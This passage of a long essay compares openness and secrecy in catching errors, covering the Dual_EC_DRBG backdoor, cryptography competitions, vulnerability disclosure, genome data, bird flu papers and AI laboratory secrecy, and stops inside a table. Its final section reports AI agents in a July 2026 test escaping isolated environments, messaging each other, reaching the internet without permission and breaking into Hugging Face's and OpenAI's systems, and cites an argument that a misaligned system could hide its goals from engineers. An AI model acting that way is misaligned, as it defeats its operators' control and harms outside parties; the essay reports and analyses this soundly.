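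Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* reports that others had noticed the same weakness earlier without drawing public attention to it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* adds that the Canadian company Certicom knew of it by 2005 and applied for patents on using it and on preventing it. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST approved the standard, but apparently hardly anyone noticed.

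NIST asked the NSA about a possible back door before approving the generator. The NSA answered that users could choose their own constants, and pressed for approval because it needed certification for devices that already used the generator. NIST looked for evidence that somebody had corrupted the generator and found none. It should also have asked whether somebody could have corrupted it, because a well-made back door of this kind leaves no evidence.

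The standard remained in place until September 2013, when newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA was working to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST reopened the standard for comment, and that month it advised against using the generator. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken its products. NIST withdrew the generator in April 2014, more than six and a half years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

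Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew the secret number, though Kostyuk and Landau think there is strong reason to believe it did. If so, Dual_EC_DRBG was an extreme case of a cherished error, because a powerful agency wanted the flaw itself. Open review found the weakness quickly, but NIST withdrew the algorithm only after a leak. NIST was legally required to consult the NSA and had far less expertise than the agency, and the academics who saw the problem had no vote.

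### Competitions that reward attackers

NIST had already developed a better procedure before Dual_EC_DRBG, partly because of an earlier failure. In 1993 the government proposed Clipper, a chip that used a classified cipher, with government agencies holding its keys in escrow. Only two of the 320 public comments NIST received were favourable, but it approved Clipper as a standard in February 1994. Few people knew that NIST's staff had also objected, and that the NSA's members of a joint working group had overruled them.

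In 1997 NIST began looking for a replacement for DES, to be called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It published draft criteria and revised them after comments and a workshop. Few academics came to the workshop, which was held at NIST's offices, so NIST scheduled later meetings to coincide with academic conferences, including one in Rome. Fifteen teams submitted complete designs, and only one team was entirely American.

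The entrants and other cryptographers then spent about two years attacking the designs and publishing what they found. Cryptographers broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the same conference where its designers presented it. NIST narrowed the fifteen designs to five finalists. Nobody believed that any of the five had a security flaw, and NIST compared them on security, cost, speed and simplicity. It chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the standard in 2001. The NSA later approved it for classified data.

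NIST had worried that the NSA might privately report a classified weakness in one of the entries. NIST would then have had to reject a design without explaining why, which would have given every losing team reason to be suspicious. This never happened, so nobody knows whether the procedure would have survived it.

The competition also rewarded people for reporting errors. A young cryptographer who breaks a famous design gets a publication and probably a job offer, whereas Roy Woodruff lost his position after disputing the claims for the X-ray laser. Rival teams had the skill and motive to find flaws in each other's designs, as the Los Alamos physicists who checked Livermore's readings did, but the teams could also make their findings public. Such a competition resembles Kantrowitz's uncoupled open programmes, except that its result becomes the official standard.

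A second competition tested the procedure more severely. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic. NIST asked for replacements in 2016, accepted 69 designs in 2017, and reduced them to 26 in 2019. In 2020 it named seven finalists and eight alternates. The finalists included Rainbow, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The alternates included SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys.

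In 2022 researchers using ordinary computers broke versions of Rainbow and SIKE, two of the fifteen candidates remaining in NIST's search for cryptography to withstand future quantum computers. In February Ward Beullens, then at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, published an attack that broke Rainbow's smallest version in about a weekend on a laptop. In July NIST kept SIKE under consideration for a further round, and before the end of the month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

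Rainbow and SIKE were broken after NIST had examined them for years, but I would be more worried by a contest in which no design was broken. Almost nobody depended on either design yet, so publishing the attacks did users very little harm. If the attacks had come after NIST adopted the designs, companies would have had to replace them in browsers, bank cards and cars, and anyone who had recorded the encrypted traffic could have read it.

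A closed review would have made that outcome more likely. The attack on SIKE used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in work unrelated to ciphers. An official choosing a panel of cleared experts would have had little reason to include someone who knew it. Any scheme that limits information to selected people has this problem, because the organiser has to guess in advance whose knowledge will matter. A hostile government that found the attack first would have kept quiet and waited for the design to become a standard.

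Still, the late failures show that a clean record is weak evidence of security. The ideas behind SIKE had been public since 2011. A design that survives the contest may have a flaw that nobody has found, or that somebody has found and kept secret. NIST allowed for this by choosing designs that rest on different kinds of mathematics. It published the first three standards in August 2024, and one of them would probably remain secure if a breakthrough defeated the other two.

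### Secrecy with an end date

A researcher who breaks an entry in a cryptography competition can publish at once, but immediately publishing a flaw in software that hospitals are running would help criminals before the hospitals could defend themselves. If the researcher tells only the manufacturer, the manufacturer may do nothing. In the early years of consumer computing, researchers often announced flaws on public mailing lists.

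Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker and sets a deadline. Both keep the flaw secret during an embargo while the maker writes a fix. The researcher publishes when the fix is ready or the deadline passes, so that users know what happened and other designers can avoid the same mistake. Some companies pay rewards, called bug bounties, for such reports.

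Delayed disclosure differs from ordinary corporate secrecy because it has a deadline. A company has good reasons to postpone an expensive repair that customers do not know they need, but a deadline takes away its control over when they find out.

TETRA is an example of a long embargo. The researchers reported their findings to the Dutch government's cyber security centre in December 2021 and first agreed to wait a year. They then extended the embargo so that manufacturers could distribute repairs, and presented the full research in August 2023, except for the details of one component, which they held back until that December. The delay gave manufacturers time to update many radios, though some models will never get an update. It did much less for users of TEA1, because nobody can lengthen its key without making the radios incompatible with existing ones. Those users needed to change ciphers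 or add a second layer of encryption, and most could not start until they learned of the flaw. An embargo is hard to justify when users must carry out the only remedy themselves.

### Is 90 days too long or too short?

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day deadline popular. If the maker produces a repair in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. The team gives the maker only seven days to produce a repair if criminals are already using the flaw.

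Project Zero's published figures suggest that its 90-day deadline works for large companies. Between 2019 and 2021 it reported 376 flaws under the deadline, and the makers repaired 351 (93 per cent). The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Only one repair missed the deadline that year, although some makers used a short grace period. These figures do not prove that the deadline caused the improvement. They also predate AI systems that can find flaws in large numbers, and they describe firms with paid security teams dealing with a famous team at Google.

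Free software projects often rely on a handful of volunteers. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data, announced the end of its bug bounty, complaining of a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Valid reports can also burden maintainers. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, and warned that 90-day disclosure periods might not hold up against the speed and volume of such discoveries.

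The best argument for a shorter embargo is that flaws now stay secret for less time. If one AI system can find a flaw, an attacker with a similar system may find it in the same week. AI also helps attackers compare the old and new versions of a program more quickly to learn what a repair changed. A long embargo then protects the maker from embarrassment but leaves users exposed.

The argument for a longer deadline is that projects can repair only so many flaws at a time. Suppose a project can repair ten flaws a week and receives 500 reports on the same day. After 90 days it will have repaired about 130, and the other 370 will become public without a repair. A shorter deadline would leave even more unrepaired, and might also lead to hurried repairs that fail or introduce new flaws.

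No single deadline can satisfy both arguments, so large companies and volunteers should probably have different ones. Large companies can use AI to write and test repairs as well as to find flaws, so a deadline shorter than 90 days seems reasonable for them. For volunteers, the person running the AI system could check every report, send those on the most dangerous flaws first with a proposed repair, and send the rest at a rate the project can handle. Each report would still have a firm deadline from the day it was sent. The weakness of this plan is that the finder would meanwhile hold a large stock of unreported flaws that would be worth stealing.

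In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Companies that include the product in their own products can then prepare for the fix, and the public can see which vendors miss their deadlines.

### When a government keeps the flaw

Intelligence agencies look for software flaws because they can use them to break into foreign computers. When the NSA finds a flaw, it can report it to the software's maker, which makes Americans safer, or keep it secret and retain a way in. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017.

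An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the product's maker submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board then decides whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and the military, but also from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, which care more about protecting systems from attack. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how valuable it is for spying. They vote if they cannot agree, and a member who loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. Agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can exempt a flaw from the process.

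The government published these rules six months after a stolen NSA tool had led to very expensive damage. The tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw the agency had found in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years. After learning of the theft, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool on the internet.

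On May 12, 2017, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts, and cost the health service an estimated £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, a destructive program called NotPetya, which both governments attributed to the Russian military, also used EternalBlue, among other methods. The White House put its total damage at more than $10 billion.

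The NSA was responsible for only part of this. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, and many victims had not installed it. Some would not have installed a patch in 2012 either, but five more years would have let owners patch or replace many machines, and attackers would not have received a finished tool. The NSA's defenders say EternalBlue produced very valuable intelligence. That may be true, but only people with security clearances can weigh it against the damage.

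The danger from EternalBlue came from theft, which officials tend to overlook when they judge a flaw by whether a rival is likely to discover it independently. The risk of theft grows with the number of people who use a tool and the number of years they use it.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process gives the decision to disclose a flaw to the kind of limited group that critics of full openness recommend. The group includes officials whose job is defence, which is an improvement on leaving the choice to the NSA. But every voting member works for the executive branch, and no hospital, software company or independent researcher takes part. In its first public count, for the 2023 financial year, the government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not say how many it was still keeping secret.

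## Biology: immediate release of genome data and restricted publication of dangerous results

Biologists produce a great deal of harmless data that is more useful the sooner others see it. In 1996 the laboratories sequencing the human genome agreed to publish their data almost immediately. A short embargo on a software flaw gives users time to protect themselves because the company can usually repair it, but biologists who discover how a virus could become more dangerous often have no repair to wait for. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two groups of flu researchers to leave out the details that would let others repeat their work.

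### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort from 1990 to 2003 to find the sequence, or order, of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Before the project, successful researchers kept their data to themselves for as long as they could, according to UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*. From 1992, the project's American funders gave laboratories six months to release their data.

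In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the main sequencing work. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis proposed that laboratories release new sequence every day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to the two men's earlier research on a nematode worm. Biologists studying the worm had long shared unfinished data to catch mistakes and avoid duplicating work. Early release would also stop the big laboratories from exploiting the data before anyone else saw it, and make it harder to patent genes whose function nobody knew.

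The agreed text was less strict than its reputation suggests. According to the summary reproduced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, laboratories should release assembled stretches "as soon as possible", and "some centres" would automatically release any stretch longer than 1,000 letters each day. Finished sequence was to go to the public databases immediately. The delegates approved the principles by a show of hands. Official reports called the vote unanimous, but Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist who had boycotted the meeting, later doubted that even a majority had supported the principles.

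Olson favoured open data but thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a large private non-profit laboratory, objected in *Science* to forcing every group to release results that nobody had checked. One delegate in Bermuda said more frankly that many colleagues disliked the idea of nightly release because it would become "infinitely obvious that things have screwed up in the past 2 weeks".

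That embarrassment is a good argument for the rule, since Kantrowitz wanted outsiders to see errors before anyone had a reason to protect them. Olson's worry was still reasonable, because a biologist who trusted a faulty sequence could waste months. The project therefore labelled unfinished data and stored it separately from finished data. In 1997 the delegates also endorsed a trial in which laboratories would exchange raw data, reassemble each other's sequences and look for discrepancies. Two laboratories would receive the same data, in the hope that they would compete to find mistakes. The delegates evidently thought public release was not enough and wanted to make particular people responsible for checking.

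### Why the laboratories complied

The principles had no legal force, and most people at the meeting had no authority to bind their governments. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, which together paid for about 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing, both wrote rapid release into their grants within months. American law let grant holders apply for patents, so the NIH could only discourage them from patenting raw sequence and warn that it would monitor whether they did.

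Laboratories also had to declare which regions of the genome they planned to sequence. From 1997 they could claim only about three times as much as they had released in the previous year, so a laboratory that held data back could claim less the next year. Participants at the meetings compared what each laboratory had promised with what it had delivered. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation".

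Foreign governments were harder to persuade. Germany's research ministry allowed its scientists to keep their data confidential for up to six months, and had promised a group of German companies three months of privileged access after that. In March 1997 the heads of the two American genome programmes wrote that a country with such a policy was, by definition, not taking part in the project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish at once. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories from the policy. It later said it could not trace any patents to the companies' early access.

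Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and let its scientists comply, but never changed its written policy. France's national centre released its own data but could not promise the same for its joint projects. Even some willing laboratories were releasing data only every three months in 1997. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that few could meet the standard of daily release, and that releasing data well before journal publication mattered more.

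The laboratories therefore complied mainly because the funders controlled the money and membership of a prestigious project, although many of the scientists also believed in the rule. Every laboratory that gave away its data also received everyone else's. But scientists earn credit through journal articles, and releasing data early risked letting outsiders publish the first analysis. From 1998 the project repeatedly revised its rules so that outsiders could use the data while its producers kept the chance to write that analysis.

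The public genome project's openness helped a rival. In 1998 Venter and Adams joined a new company, later named Celera, which planned to sequence the genome faster and sell access to it. Celera used the public project's data, while the public project had no equivalent right to Celera's. This did little harm because the project's purpose was to get the sequence into general use, whereas a weapons laboratory would regard a rival's use of its data as a disaster. The project's leaders also cited daily release when they persuaded Congress to keep funding them.

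### How much research openness added

Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, when it published a draft genome. The public project carried on, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. In the meantime, Celera controlled the use of genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could view the data free for non-commercial research if they agreed not to redistribute it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

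Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how much such restrictions reduced later research and diagnostic testing. Of 27,882 known genes, Celera had held 1,682 for up to two years. By 2009 these had an average of 1.2 papers each on links between the gene and a disease or other trait, while other genes sequenced in the same year had 2.1. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

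Those gaps exaggerate the effect, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself, before and after it became public. In simplified form, her equation for gene *g* in year *t* is

papers(*g*, *t*) = gene effect(*g*) + year effect(*t*) + β × Celera(*g*, *t*) + error.

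The gene effect controls for anything permanent about a gene, such as its medical importance, and the year effect controls for anything that changed for all genes at once, such as research funding. Celera(*g*, *t*) is 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 afterwards, so β measures the effect of Celera's control. Williams estimated β at about −0.11 papers per gene per year, a reduction equal to 45 per cent of the average.

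In a third test, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Before 2002 the two groups had attracted similar amounts of research, and nothing she could observe predicted which genes would come out first. Researchers were soon publishing on both groups at about the same rate. But several years later they still knew of fewer links between the later group and diseases or traits, as if the lost year of research had never been made up. Across all her tests, Williams puts the reduction in later research and product development at about 20 to 30 per cent.

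A study of laboratory mice reached a similar figure. The chemical company DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice and restricted how academics could use them. In the late 1990s the NIH signed agreements that loosened those restrictions. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared citations to the papers that first described the affected mice with citations to those that first described unaffected mice, before and after the agreements. According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that citations rose by 20 to 40 per cent more for the affected mice.

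More of the later work came from new researchers and explored new directions. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, although defenders of such restrictions usually argue that inventors need them as a reward.

Neither study shows that every kind of ownership slows research. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications on human genes and found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later work. A patent publishes what it covers, but academics could read Celera's data too, so publication alone cannot explain why patents and Celera's ownership had different effects. Part of the reason may be that researchers had to sign an agreement with Celera before using its data at all. Williams did not try to judge whether Celera did more harm than good overall. Its arrival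 pushed the public project to finish two years early, which brought forward research on every gene.

These are the best measurements in any of the cases so far, but like Gross's study of secret wartime patents, they measure lost follow-on work, not undetected errors. A paper counts the same whether it corrects an earlier mistake or repeats it. To test whether openness helps people find errors, a study would need to compare how quickly researchers corrected mistakes in Celera's sequence and in the public one.

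### The bird flu papers

The genome data presented almost no information hazard, since a criminal could do little with it. Research on the bird flu virus H5N1 posed a greater hazard. By 2011 the virus had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, produced altered forms that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and what warning signs to look for. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

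The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended, for the first time, that journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and results that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 nearly forty flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

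The plan to share the full papers only with selected readers failed before anyone used it. Public health officials in Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, where the virus was infecting people, had an obvious claim to the details because they might recognise a dangerous change in local samples. So did vaccine makers and many flu laboratories. With so many recipients, a leak was likely. Nobody had decided who would hold the full papers, who would approve requests, or which country's law would apply.

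American law made it harder to share the details only with the scientists who needed them. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should classify federally funded basic research if it needs to control it for national security, but classification would have shut out most of the foreign scientists who needed the details. Export rules exempt published research, but researchers who deliberately withhold part of their work may need a licence before showing that part to a foreigner. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*.

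In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, many of them flu specialists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. Most of the group concluded that nobody could set up a system of restricted access quickly enough, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March, read revised versions and heard new evidence. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

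The board gave several reasons for changing its mind. It no longer thought the papers would immediately help somebody cause harm, and it had heard more about their value for monitoring outbreaks. The revised text also made clear that, contrary to what many people had assumed, Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. Fouchier made this correction under questioning, and readers of a shortened paper would have found it harder to check. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained that the officials who organised the March meeting had chosen speakers who favoured publication. The board had the skill and access to judge the papers, but if he was right, those officials controlled part of what it heard.

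The dispute is weaker evidence against selective disclosure than it appears, because officials tried to set up a worldwide system in about three months, after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his at a conference. Their failure shows that such a system needs a custodian, a procedure and a legal basis in place before a dangerous result exists.

### American policy in 2026

The US government has since moved its main control from publication to the research itself. A 2024 policy required extra oversight of research that could make pathogens more dangerous, but the government quickly withdrew it, as Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) recount in a study of the biosafety staff who had to apply it. The White House approved a replacement on July 20, 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the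 federal office for health emergencies.

The new policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and restricts some work with foreign partners. The ban covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread (Clemson University, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Officials now judge the possible consequences of the work instead of checking it against a short list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The ban would probably cover both ferret experiments.

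Refusing to fund an experiment avoids having to choose who may read the result, but it also gives up whatever the experiment would have taught. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Officials also now judge what is too dangerous before there are any results, so a scientist who thinks they have misjudged a proposal can dispute their reasoning but has no data to show them. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the policy adds independent assessments of some projects, which could help if the assessors are free to disagree with the officials who appointed them.

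### Managed access to a hazardous dataset

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for sequences that could help someone make a toxin or virus. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, found that AI tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that this software usually missed it. They did the work on computers and did not make the proteins.

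The researchers took a paper on this to a workshop that October. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, advised them against distributing it. They instead worked privately with screening companies on a fix, much as someone who finds a software flaw works with its maker. Wittmann and eleven co-authors published the full study in *Science* in October 2025, after several companies had updated their software. The updated tools still missed about 3 per cent of the altered proteins that seemed most likely to work.

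The paper openly describes the weakness and how well the repairs performed. Some of the data and code could help somebody evade screening, so the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds them separately. IBBIS sorts the material into levels by how dangerous it is. Applicants must give their name, institution and reason for wanting the material, and an expert committee at IBBIS decides whether the request is legitimate. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use the material and whom they tell. An endowment pays for the archive, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

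This design is much better than the one officials attempted in 2012. It had a keeper, a procedure and money before the paper appeared, and *Science* accepted the arrangement as a condition of publishing. The problem was also easier, because the people who most need the data write or test screening software, and they are far fewer than the health officials and laboratories that had a claim to the bird flu results. Everyone else can understand the main finding without the restricted files.

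Checking the finding is harder. A scientist who suspects that the repairs work less well than the paper claims needs the restricted data to test this, and must ask IBBIS for it. One of the paper's authors worked at IBBIS, and several others worked for companies that make or use screening software. The work required their expertise, and nothing suggests that anyone has refused a critic or would want to. But people with an interest in the result have ties to those who decide who may check it. IBBIS could easily reduce this problem by letting refused applicants appeal to someone with no connection to the paper, and by publishing how many requests it refuses and why.

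The arrangement allows IBBIS to release restricted material once the danger has subsided, for example because screening has improved enough to make the old data useless to an attacker. Microsoft's public description of the arrangement gives no date for reviewing the restrictions. Without a deadline like Project Zero's, they could outlast their purpose because nobody reviews them. A yearly review, with published reasons for any extension, would avoid this without committing IBBIS to release anything dangerous.

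## AI laboratories: secrecy, the 2026 incidents and who was told

IBBIS became the keeper of the protein screening data before *Science* published the paper. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems have no outside keeper for their work, and mostly decide for themselves who may look at it. In July 2026 AI agents run by one of these companies, OpenAI, broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task without a person approving each step. It took OpenAI nine days from the break-in to discover that its agents were responsible, although some of its staff had seen related behaviour in May.

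### What the laboratories publish

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Many companies keep the weights private and sell access through an online interface, so they can watch how customers use the model and cut off abusers. This was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises a yearly Stanford University survey. Few developers published their training code.

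For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities check what each company discloses against 100 indicators, including its training data, computing power, model design and customers' use of the model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 13 companies an average score of 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this edition as the current one in October 2026, though it put the average at 40.

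The researchers had made several indicators stricter, which explains part of the fall, but the companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The researchers also have some connection to the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman started a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

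IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell to other businesses scored considerably higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers insist on answers before buying.

A company can publish a model's weights without publishing the information outsiders need to judge it. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that release their weights, scored only 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

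The index also covers only models that companies have released. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the ones it scored, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so OpenAI could have scored 100 without disclosing that it existed.

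Laboratories keep secrets to stay ahead of competitors, to prevent theft and to stop criminals from misusing their models. Theft and misuse are good reasons to keep the weights secret, since nobody can recall them once they are public. They are much weaker reasons to hide a model's size or a record of what went wrong in testing. Competition is a bigger reason for withholding that information. It also used to encourage openness, because talented researchers preferred employers who let them publish.

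### The argument over building AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the research non-profit AI Futures Project, expects the secrecy to get worse as the systems improve. He gives his reasons in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which appeared by April 2025. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new capability. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

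Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of company executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. The officials would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with a system that had the wrong goals while believing it had the right ones. Engineers can find and fix most faults by watching what a system does, but a system with the wrong goals might act to stop them from noticing. Staff would also judge it in a hurry, with much of the research automated.

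This is Kantrowitz's argument with the added difficulty that the error itself may resist correction. Kokotajlo admits that his evidence is thin. The probabilities in one of his footnotes are little help, since they add up to only 95 per cent and include two categories he never defines.

People who want locked-down laboratories or a single state project reply that openness would help rivals and thieves. A government could go further than a company to keep AI research secret, and the born-secret rule for nuclear data gives it a precedent. Kokotajlo used to partly agree. He thought announcing progress would make competitors race harder, and that the winner would be somebody who cut corners on safety. He changed his mind because he now believes competitors are already racing as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would find out about an American project even if the American public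 did not.

He would still keep the weights secret. As a compromise, he proposes that companies publish the test scores of their internal models and a written argument for why those models are safe, which their employees could criticise in public without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would also get monitored access to every model in internal use.

Ten thousand researchers would hold a great many access keys. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, disclosed that somebody had stolen its access key to an AI company's model after a researcher put the key on a personal machine. METR noticed a large rise in usage, worked out that it did not come from an evaluation, cancelled the researcher's access and told the company. It found no sign that the thief had got anything else. The case shows that outside checkers do add to the risk of theft, but also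 that losing a key is much less serious than losing the model's weights, because a company can cancel a key.

A reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* raised a different objection, that publicity would do little to spread power. He argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman system holds the power, and that telling the president would probably just move that choice to the White House. This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's hope of preventing a takeover by a small group, but it does not affect his other claim, that more critics would find more faults.

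### Bostrom's division of openness by kind

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) points out that a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others, with different effects. Bostrom was most worried about openness in science and source code. If everybody has the same methods, the leading developers will be closer together, and the leader may be unable to stop and make its system safe. A leader that is *L* months ahead can complete a safety measure that takes *S* months and keep its lead only if *S* < *L*, and publishing its methods reduces *L*. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable.

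Bostrom used six months as his example of *S*. In September 2026, Mozilla put the gap between the best closed models and the best models with public weights at about four months. A leader that stopped for six months would fall behind models that anyone can download, even if its closed competitors stopped too. Secrecy has not given the leading laboratories the margin on which Bostrom's argument depends, although the margin might be even smaller if they published everything.

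Bostrom reached a different conclusion about safety methods, calling openness about them "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. Developers can quickly test whether a system is capable, but they get much less feedback on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside critics are therefore likely to help more with safety than with performance. He also generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush.

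Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but it might also intensify the race. Bostrom's analysis and Kokotajlo's proposal differ mainly on this point. Both men would share safety work, and neither wants the most dangerous technical material to circulate freely at the end of the race. Their disagreement depends on whether rivals would speed up after an announcement, which neither of them measured.

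Bostrom thought laboratories might be open in the early years, when they have little to lose by it, and close later. A policy of openness that a company can reverse is not a credible promise to share. He noted in the same paper that OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. Eight years after the paper, OpenAI scored zero in the transparency index for basic information about its model.

### What happened at Hugging Face

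Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, including the internal prototype, could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments, but they got onto the internet, shared information with each other and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. This was a control incident, meaning that AI agents, without instruction, took significant actions that broke the limits their operator had set.

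OpenAI described several earlier and later incidents in its technical report. Each has its own dates for when it happened, when it was detected, when those affected were told and when it was made public.

| What the agents did | Date | OpenAI noticed | Those affected learned | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left each other messages and reached the internet without permission, during training | May 12–26 | Around May 26 | Leaders of incident response did not know about the message board in early July | August 5 |
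| Took control of an internal store of software | June 26 to July 4 | June 27 and July 5 | July 6 (JFrog, which makes the store's software) | By August 26 |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face found the break-in itself, and learned the source on July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Took control of some of OpenAI's research systems | July 19 | July 19 | OpenAI was the victim | August 5 |

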